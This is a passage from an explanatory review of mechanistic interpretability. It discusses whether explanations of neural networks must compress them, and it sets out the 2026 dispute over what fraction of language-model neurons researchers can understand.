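For example, replacing 100 black-or-white pixels with 10 yes-or-no concepts reduces the number of cases to check from 2^100 to 1,024. But the theorem requires only that *K* be smaller than *D*, so it also allows 99 concepts, which would leave 2^99 cases.

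The proof counts cases as if every concept were a yes-or-no question. Five concepts that can each take ten values have 100,000 combinations, far more than the 1,024 possible versions of a ten-pixel black-and-white image. The number of concepts therefore doesn't determine how long the check takes.

A bigger limitation is that the proof counts only the steps from the concepts to the output. Suppose the only concept is the output itself, such as "even". This keeps all the relevant information and reduces the check to two cases, but it leaves out how the network got from the pixels to "even", which is now the only difficult part.

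The theorem also assumes that people check a table case by case. But if a model and a reader add the same 100 numbers in different orders, simple algebra shows that they always agree, without a table. The theorem therefore supports the narrower claim that checking a table of cases is practical only when the set of relevant variables is small enough. It does not show that an explanation must be shorter than the network's weights.

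### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a network makes it possible to prove facts about it with less computation. In this method, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated highest on their rubric, a program examines the network's weights and returns the guaranteed accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured proof length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

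Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers, each from a different random starting point, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Average accuracy was 99.92%. The models all worked in much the same way. Each put about 3.4 times as much attention on a number as on the next lower one, then copied the numbers it attended to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. They also checked the approach on 604 more models, trained on lists of various lengths.

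| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Analyse the network's three pathways separately | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Use the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Use the full explanation, with cruder estimates | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |

The last column estimates how many values someone would still need after the explanation to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming the explanation's general structure is right. Running every input explains nothing, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 64^4 inputs, or 2^30 values.

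Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts of the proof they could not shorten seemed to match the parts of the network they did not understand, such as exactly how it copied numbers. Proofs of the same length tended to give better guarantees for networks that fitted the simple explanation more closely.

Some of the link between short proofs and understanding is probably built in, because a proof has to check whatever the explanation leaves open. The experiment also shows that understanding helps to shorten proofs, but not that understanding a network requires a short proof. Its main strength is that a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee, not make it false, because the program checks the actual weights and uses the worst case for anything unexplained.

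This caution is also the method's main obstacle. The networks' weights deviate slightly from the simple pattern, in ways that look like noise. These deviations do little harm in practice, but without an explanation of why, a proof must allow for them combining in the most damaging way. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix behind the attention pattern separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors do not build up. If so, someone could understand a network's algorithm and still need measurements to know that the noise is harmless.

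### Short descriptions that are hard to read

Even if understanding a large network requires compression, a compressed description may not help anyone understand it. Queloz and Beckmann compare two ways to shorten the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Kepler summarised them in three laws of motion, while a stenographer could have copied them in shorthand. Only Kepler's laws help predict where Venus will be next year.

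Neural networks can have very short descriptions that are just as unhelpful. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the game-playing program AlphaZero learned without human data, using only the rules of a game and a training algorithm, both simple to describe. Anyone with those, the original random numbers and enough computing power could recreate its weights exactly. This description is far shorter than the weights, but it does not explain why AlphaZero chooses one move over another.

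Web developers often shorten their programs by deleting comments and replacing descriptive names with single letters, which makes the code much harder to read without changing what it does. Similarly, the small network that squeezed five inputs into two numbers is more compact than one with a separate neuron for each input, but the separate neurons would be easier to interpret. Researchers who want to understand a network therefore want to undo some of its compression.

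A longer explanation can also be easier to use. An aircraft maintenance manual would be shorter without its index, headings and repeated warnings, but engineers would take longer to find and apply the right instructions. Each task requires only a few pages, so they do not need to remember the whole manual. A long explanation of a network could work the same way if a reader could understand each part separately.

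One reply is that these examples leave out part of the length. In logic, a single symbol, ↑, meaning "not both", can replace "and", "or", "not" and the other usual connectives. The logician Jean Nicod reduced the rules of ordinary propositional logic to one axiom written with this symbol. But "A or B" becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B), and "A if and only if B" takes 12 letters instead of 2. Queloz and Beckmann argue that description length already accounts for this, because the total includes everything people go on to write in the new notation. This is a good reply for logic, but not for the shortened web program, which is shorter in total.

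### The choice of language

Description length seems objective because changing the language can change it only by a limited amount. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*. As Finzi and colleagues explain, for any two general-purpose programming languages there is a constant *C* such that

|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *C* for every *x*.

This is because a program in one language can run in the other if we first add an interpreter, a program that translates between them. The interpreter's length does not depend on *x*. Wilkenfeld uses this result to argue that the choice of language matters little if there is enough data.

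The constant may matter a great deal for explanations of a single network. Suppose *C* is 10,000 bits, and two explanations take 3,000 and 5,000 bits in one language. In another language, the first could take 12,000 bits and the second 1,000. The shorter explanation is guaranteed to stay shorter only if the two lengths differ by more than 2*C*, or 20,000 bits.

For a human reader, the constant is like background knowledge. An engineer needs only a few sentences to learn how the modular addition network uses Fourier transforms, but someone who has never heard of Fourier transforms needs to read a textbook chapter first. The chapter is worth reading if it helps to explain many networks, just as a dictionary of features is worth its length if it helps to describe many activations. But a person cannot load a textbook the way a computer loads an interpreter, and the theorem covers only length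 in bits, not the time it takes to learn.

### Adding a cost for the reader

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, give the most developed account of how compression and understanding can come apart. They divide the cost of an explanation into two parts, which together make up its compositional description length:

total cost = representation cost + interpretation cost.

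The representation cost is the number of bits needed to describe a network's parts and how they connect. It is the same for every reader once we choose a code. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate what the parts do to concepts that a particular reader understands. Gauderis and colleagues' parsimony criterion is that a more compact version of a network gives a better explanation only if

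fall in representation cost ≥ rise in interpretation cost.

They illustrate the representation cost with a small classifier that identifies two kinds of animal and two colours from 64 inputs. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each part or connection in the diagram. As a single block, the classifier takes 2,096 bits. Dividing it into parts for animals and colours reduces this to 1,824, but the colour part still receives information it does not need from the animal part. Removing this link eliminates eight weights and one connection, or 80 bits, which lowers the total to 1,744. The parts are no harder to interpret afterwards, so the change is an improvement by this criterion.

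Now suppose the simpler colour part used an unfamiliar scale based on the wavelength of light. A physicist needs 50 extra bits to relate the scale to ordinary colours, and a painter needs 120 (both figures are invented).

| | Representation cost | Physicist's interpretation cost | Physicist's total | Painter's interpretation cost | Painter's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,824 | 500 | 2,324 | 500 | 2,324 |
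| After | 1,744 | 550 | 2,294 | 620 | 2,364 |

The same compression improves the explanation by 30 bits for the physicist and worsens it by 40 for the painter. Whether a shorter description is better can therefore depend on the reader, even when everyone agrees on its length.

The criterion is precise, but using it requires a value for the interpretation cost, which Gauderis and colleagues do not measure for any reader. An experimenter could perhaps estimate it by finding the shortest explanation that lets a particular group of readers pass a test. The total cost is also only an upper bound on the length of the explanation, so lowering it does not guarantee a shorter explanation.

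### Explanatory optimism

Researchers mostly try to reduce the representation cost and hope the interpretation cost does not rise too much. Gauderis and colleagues connect this hope to a conjecture by Ayonrinde and Jaburi called the weak principle of explanatory optimism. It holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system if its implicit knowledge is not too complex. The intuition is that a network succeeds by using regularities in the world, and people often have concepts for the same regularities.

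Human players have learned new chess concepts from a model, which is some evidence for this optimism. Still, the conjecture is hard to test because it does not specify which behaviour is important or how much complexity is too much. If nobody could understand some behaviour, a defender could always reply that the knowledge behind it was too complex.

Gauderis and colleagues' theorems give a condition under which compression would reliably help, without assuming that the conjecture is true. The condition is that whenever a code gives one version of a network a shorter description than another, the reader finds that version at least as easy to interpret. Reducing the representation cost then never raises the interpretation cost, so every compression meets the parsimony criterion.

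This guarantee depends on a code that already ranks networks as the reader would, so its designer must know or guess in advance which networks the reader finds easier. Gauderis and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions to networks that are sparse, low-dimensional or hierarchical. These are reasonable guesses, but only tests on readers can confirm them. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that the simple 8-bit code in the classifier example has no such guarantee. In the wavelength version, that code ranks the networks wrongly for both readers, although the physicist still benefits because the saving is large enough.

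### Readers with limited computation

Ordinary description length also ignores how much work it takes to find or use a description. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string of ones and zeros. The shortest description of the string is the generator and the key, but a reader who does not know the key may have no practical way to discover it, so the string looks random to them.

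Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity for observers with limited computation. They use the usual two-part description length but consider only programs that run within a time limit. The length of the best such program is the epiplexity, which represents the structure the observer can find. The bits still needed to encode the data with that program represent what looks random to the observer. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of secure pseudorandom generators, assuming these exist, has almost no epiplexity for an observer with a realistic time limit.

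The measure also helps explain why a longer description can be more useful. Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited computing power could predict everything by running the rules. An observer with less power predicts better by also learning which kinds of objects appear on the grid and how they move, even though this description takes more bits. Similarly, someone trying to predict AlphaZero's moves might do better with a long account of its strategies than with the short program that trained it.

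Gauderis and colleagues mention epiplexity as a possible improvement on their own measure, because standard description length assumes unlimited computation and so is a poor model of people. Epiplexity limits computation time, but this is still a crude model of a person because it leaves out what the person already knows. Finzi and colleagues also estimate epiplexity by training neural networks, which store the structure they find in weights that people cannot easily read.

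### Leaving out detail

Useful explanations often leave things out. The ideal gas law ignores the forces between molecules and still predicts the pressure in a balloon well. Wilkenfeld's definition requires accuracy, but he is willing to drop the requirement if philosophers show that false simplifications can produce understanding.

Gauderis and colleagues instead require that someone who reads the explanation of a part be able to reconstruct what the part does to within a chosen margin of error. This excludes useless explanations such as "it is a mathematical function", which is short and true of every part. Among the explanations that meet the requirement, they prefer the shortest.

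An explanation that reconstructs every part of a network exactly also recovers the behaviour of the whole network, but small errors in the parts can build up, as Gross and colleagues found. Suppose a network has ten steps, and each step doubles any error it receives and adds one unit of its own. The final error is then 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 units, although each step would pass a separate test with a tolerance of one unit. Researchers therefore have to test the combined explanation as well as its parts.

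The result also depends on which inputs researchers use to measure error. Gauderis and colleagues allow ordinary inputs only, task-relevant inputs only, or deliberately altered inputs. If a neuron behaves unexpectedly on one input in 10,000, a description that ignores this can still have a tiny average error. That description may be good enough for someone who wants to know what the neuron usually does, but not for an investigator looking for rare dangerous behaviour.

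## The 2026 dispute over how many neurons can be understood

Anyone measuring how many neurons people understand has to decide whether a neuron's rare behaviour matters, how strong an activation has to be to count, and who judges. In October and November 2026, researchers made these choices differently, and their figures for how understandable language models are ranged from about 90% to less than 0.01%.

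### Two low figures from 2023

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* contrasted a new estimate with two figures from 2023. One came from *Towards Monosemanticity*, in which Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer language model on a rubric with a maximum score of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

The other came from the OpenAI study by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, which scored descriptions by how well they predicted a neuron's activations. By its most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, or roughly 5,200 of the 307,200 in GPT-2. Even within this study, the share depended heavily on the threshold, since about a fifth as many neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8.

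### Cammarata's estimate

Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now works at the interpretability company Goodfire and thinks much of the earlier pessimism was mistaken. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

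A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output range. In many recent language models, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Counting the sides separately makes a high figure easier to reach. If 90% of poles have one main job, between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job on each side, and those two jobs may be unrelated.

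The essay also tries to explain why such different inputs can activate the same neuron. The usual explanation is superposition, in which unrelated features share a neuron because the network has too few neurons. Cammarata attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to related things during training. For example, one neuron that detected "iy" grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". A judge who had not followed the neuron through training might miss the connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

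Image models provide some evidence that networks themselves have become easier to interpret. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata reports that improvements to the architecture made 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easily interpretable, without changing the model's size or training data. The rise since 2023 may therefore be partly real, although "easily interpretable" is again a judgement.

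Cammarata acknowledges how much the 90% depends on such judgements. The share changes with how weak the activations included in the audit are and with what counts as "one thing", such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one job or two. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its activations that seemed unrelated occurred where the next word was "boat", but the auditing tool missed this because it used only earlier words. When he examined strong activations more closely in smaller samples, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

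The definition of a strong activation also affects the result. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10 and only 1,000 tokens in a million bring it above 5. A judge who looks at activations above half the maximum sees those 1,000 tokens. One who looks at the top 1% sees 10,000, including 9,000 weaker ones, and is more likely to find a second function. Cammarata would rather not standardise this choice across neurons, because he thinks each neuron's natural range is informative. That may be sensible for studying a neuron, but it makes the percentage harder for another group to reproduce.

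He included an overall number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he calls it a "broad pointer" rather than a precise figure. The audit did not also cover GPT-2 or a network with random weights, so it is unclear how much of the 90% is due to Qwen3-32B and how much to a generous definition of a main job.

### Three tests in place of one label

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single label with three tests. The team, which included Cammarata and other Goodfire researchers, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

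The researchers first tested for sparsity by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by 2.9%. The weakest activations differ from token to token, so this does not mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

A 2.9% rise in loss is an average, so it can include much larger rises on some tokens. If the original loss were 2 nats, it would rise by 0.058, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. If the whole rise fell on 1% of tokens, the model would assign the correct continuation a probability about 330 times lower on those tokens. A small percentage rise can also equal the gains from much of training. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 8.5% returned the prediction error to its level after 12% of training.

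The second test examined how many roles each neuron has. Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove a neuron's activation and which later ones used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". The majority of neurons had either one mode or one with overwhelmingly more causal effect than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for "Tornado". "The majority" is a much weaker claim than 90%, but the criterion is better because it depends on how the network uses the neuron rather than on whether a judge thinks its inputs look alike.

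This part of the study includes baselines that replace neurons with random directions. A clustering method can sort almost anything into a few groups, so if random directions had as few modes as neurons do, the small number of modes would reflect the method more than the network. These baselines cannot support the 90% figure, which came from a different audit of a different model.

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model given a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would activate in a passage, when the comparison was random text. Even the vague description in the earlier flight example got a perfect score on this easy comparison, so the 95% shows that the descriptions identify roughly the right subject, but not that they get its boundaries right.

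Simulating the neuron token by token was harder. Tigges and colleagues first measured how much damage ablating a neuron did to the model, then replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, which may be less than 73% of the total. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 10 units and even the best simulation could repair only 8, the descriptions would have repaired about 5.8. The measure still improves on the correlation used in 2023 because it weights each wrong prediction by its effect on the model.

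The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Writing such a text requires a description that captures something real about the neuron, but the description may cover only part of what the neuron responds to.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, which is also where the descriptions are most precise. The findings therefore apply mainly to roughly 6% of a neuron's activations. That focus is reasonable if the other activations have little effect. The researchers conclude that a neuron's important activations have a few functions that a short description can cover, but they accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

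### How many neurons a reader would have to follow

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that neurons were as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders. But even a small share of a model's neurons can be too many for a person to follow.

The anonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated Goodfire's sparsity test on 23 open models and showed how much the result for Goodfire's own model depends on the counting rule. Goodfire kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left intact a shared expert that processes every token. Counting the shared expert's neurons as well raises the share kept to about 18%, which is consistent with a shared expert of 512 neurons (832/4,608). Ranking all the neurons together and removing the weakest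 is more efficient, and the model then needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. With the same limit on loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At ten seconds per neuron, a person would need 33 days of nonstop work to examine the neurons for a single token. The number also rose in the other three model families that don't use a mixture of experts, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

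inneratom-ai raise a further doubt about mixture-of-experts models. In two of them, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. When the researchers sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. They have not tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

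Far fewer neurons may be enough for a particular prediction. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looked for groups of neurons that a model uses together. For one group, the researchers kept only six neurons and four always-on neurons across six layers and removed all the others in those layers, which largely preserved the model's prediction (median KL divergence 0.053). They left the other layers intact, and many prompts had no such explanation. The study found some computations that a person could follow, but the 286,000 figure is a better guide to how much there is to follow in ordinary text.

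### What neurons add to the output

A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still do the same thing for each. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. The researchers used a tool called the J-lens to interpret that list.

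One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John" to the output, so it has a single function, though a judge who saw only the inputs would probably say it had two unrelated ones. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The share of neurons that ever do so could be higher. For example, if 10% of neurons did it a tenth of the time, that would still be 1% of cases. The figure also depends on someone's judgment of whether two concepts are unrelated.

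Neurons can look less tidy when only their inputs are studied. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to split neurons into narrower subunits, illustrates this with three neurons from a Gemma model with 270 million parameters. One responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, which are hard to cover with a single description, yet its automated interpretability score was 0.93. A high score therefore does not guarantee that a neuron has a single function. The inputs also do not show whether this neuron contributes one concept or several to the output.

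### Less than 0.01%

Some prominent researchers thought Cammarata's essay made the field look much further along than it is. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier.

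Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) summarises him as objecting that the claim stretches the word "readable" too far.

These reports gave no unit or method for Hilton's figure, so nobody could check it or compare it directly with the 90%. The two figures could both be true if they measure different things. For example, a model with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs of neurons that might interact. If researchers knew the main job of 900,000 neurons and had explained 10 million interactions, they would understand 90% of the neurons but only 0.002% of the interactions. These numbers are hypothetical, and many of the pairs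 may hardly interact at all. Another possible unit is training compute. If a program built only from what people understand predicted text as well as a model trained with 0.01% of the original's compute, someone might say that people understand 0.01% of the original.

Potts's first criticism was fair in October, because the essay's subtitle calls it informal and a working hypothesis, and its percentages came from preliminary audits. The November studies provide much more evidence about single neurons, but they do less to answer the complaint that the underlying problems are as hard as before. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

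Practical tests bearing on the same complaint had mixed results. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text. These neurons generally did better than keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. These results show that neurons are useful, but not that researchers understand most of what a model does.

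Averages over ordinary text are also a poor guide to unusual situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain and anticipate unexpected harmful behaviour. A neuron's rare mode might matter most in those cases, even if it hardly affects the average loss.

### Which figures conflict

| Figure | Unit | Criterion | Judge | Threshold | Baseline given with the figure |
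|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: median of 0 out of 14 | neuron in a one-layer model | score on a rubric | a rater | none | none |
| OpenAI, 2023: about 1.7% | neuron in GPT-2 | a description predicts activations | a language model | the study's most generous | none |
| Cammarata: roughly 90% | neuron pole in Qwen3-32B | one main job | Goodfire's audits | how weak an activation counts, and what is "one thing" | none |
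| Tigges and colleagues: loss up 2.9% | activation on one token | effect of removal | none needed | weakest 92.2% removed | intact model |
| Tigges and colleagues: the majority | neuron | one mode, or one dominant mode | clustering of circuits | how dominant a mode must be | random directions |
| Tigges and colleagues: 95% | passage of text | a description predicts whether the neuron activates | a judge model | what counts as activating | random text |
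| Tigges and colleagues: 73% | a neuron's strong activations | simulated values repair the damage | a judge model | strong activations only | most damage that could be repaired |
| Shone and Dunlap: about 1% or fewer | one case of a neuron contributing to the output | two unrelated concepts at once | readings of the neuron's output | what counts as unrelated | none |
| Hilton: less than 0.01% | not stated | not stated | not stated | not stated | none |

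The 1.7% and 90% figures come from tests with different models, units, criteria and judges, so they do not contradict each other. They also do not show how much progress researchers made between 2023 and 2026, because nobody has applied the same test at both dates. The 73% figure is the most comparable to the 2023 score, but it covers only strong activations and measures repaired damage instead of correlation.

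The 7.8%, 12% and 18% figures for Goodfire's model are also compatible. The first and last describe the same set of neurons with and without the shared expert, and the 12% comes from a different way of choosing which neurons to keep. Shone and Dunlap's result fits well with Cammarata's, but it does not confirm the 90% figure, because a neuron that adds one concept to the output may still respond to inputs that an auditor would count as several jobs. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study that would test the 90% figure directly.

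The dispute is about why a single neuron responds to different things. If superposition is the main reason, each neuron in a smaller network should combine more unrelated features, whereas if Cammarata is right, each should cover a broader category. He trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in smaller networks cover broader categories. One neuron in a small network covered many kinds of car, while a large network had separate neurons for particular cars. The same experiment on language models would be more relevant to the dispute. The three neurons in *DUNE* come from a very small language model and look more like combinations of unrelated features, but three examples chosen as illustrations don't show what most of the model's neurons do.
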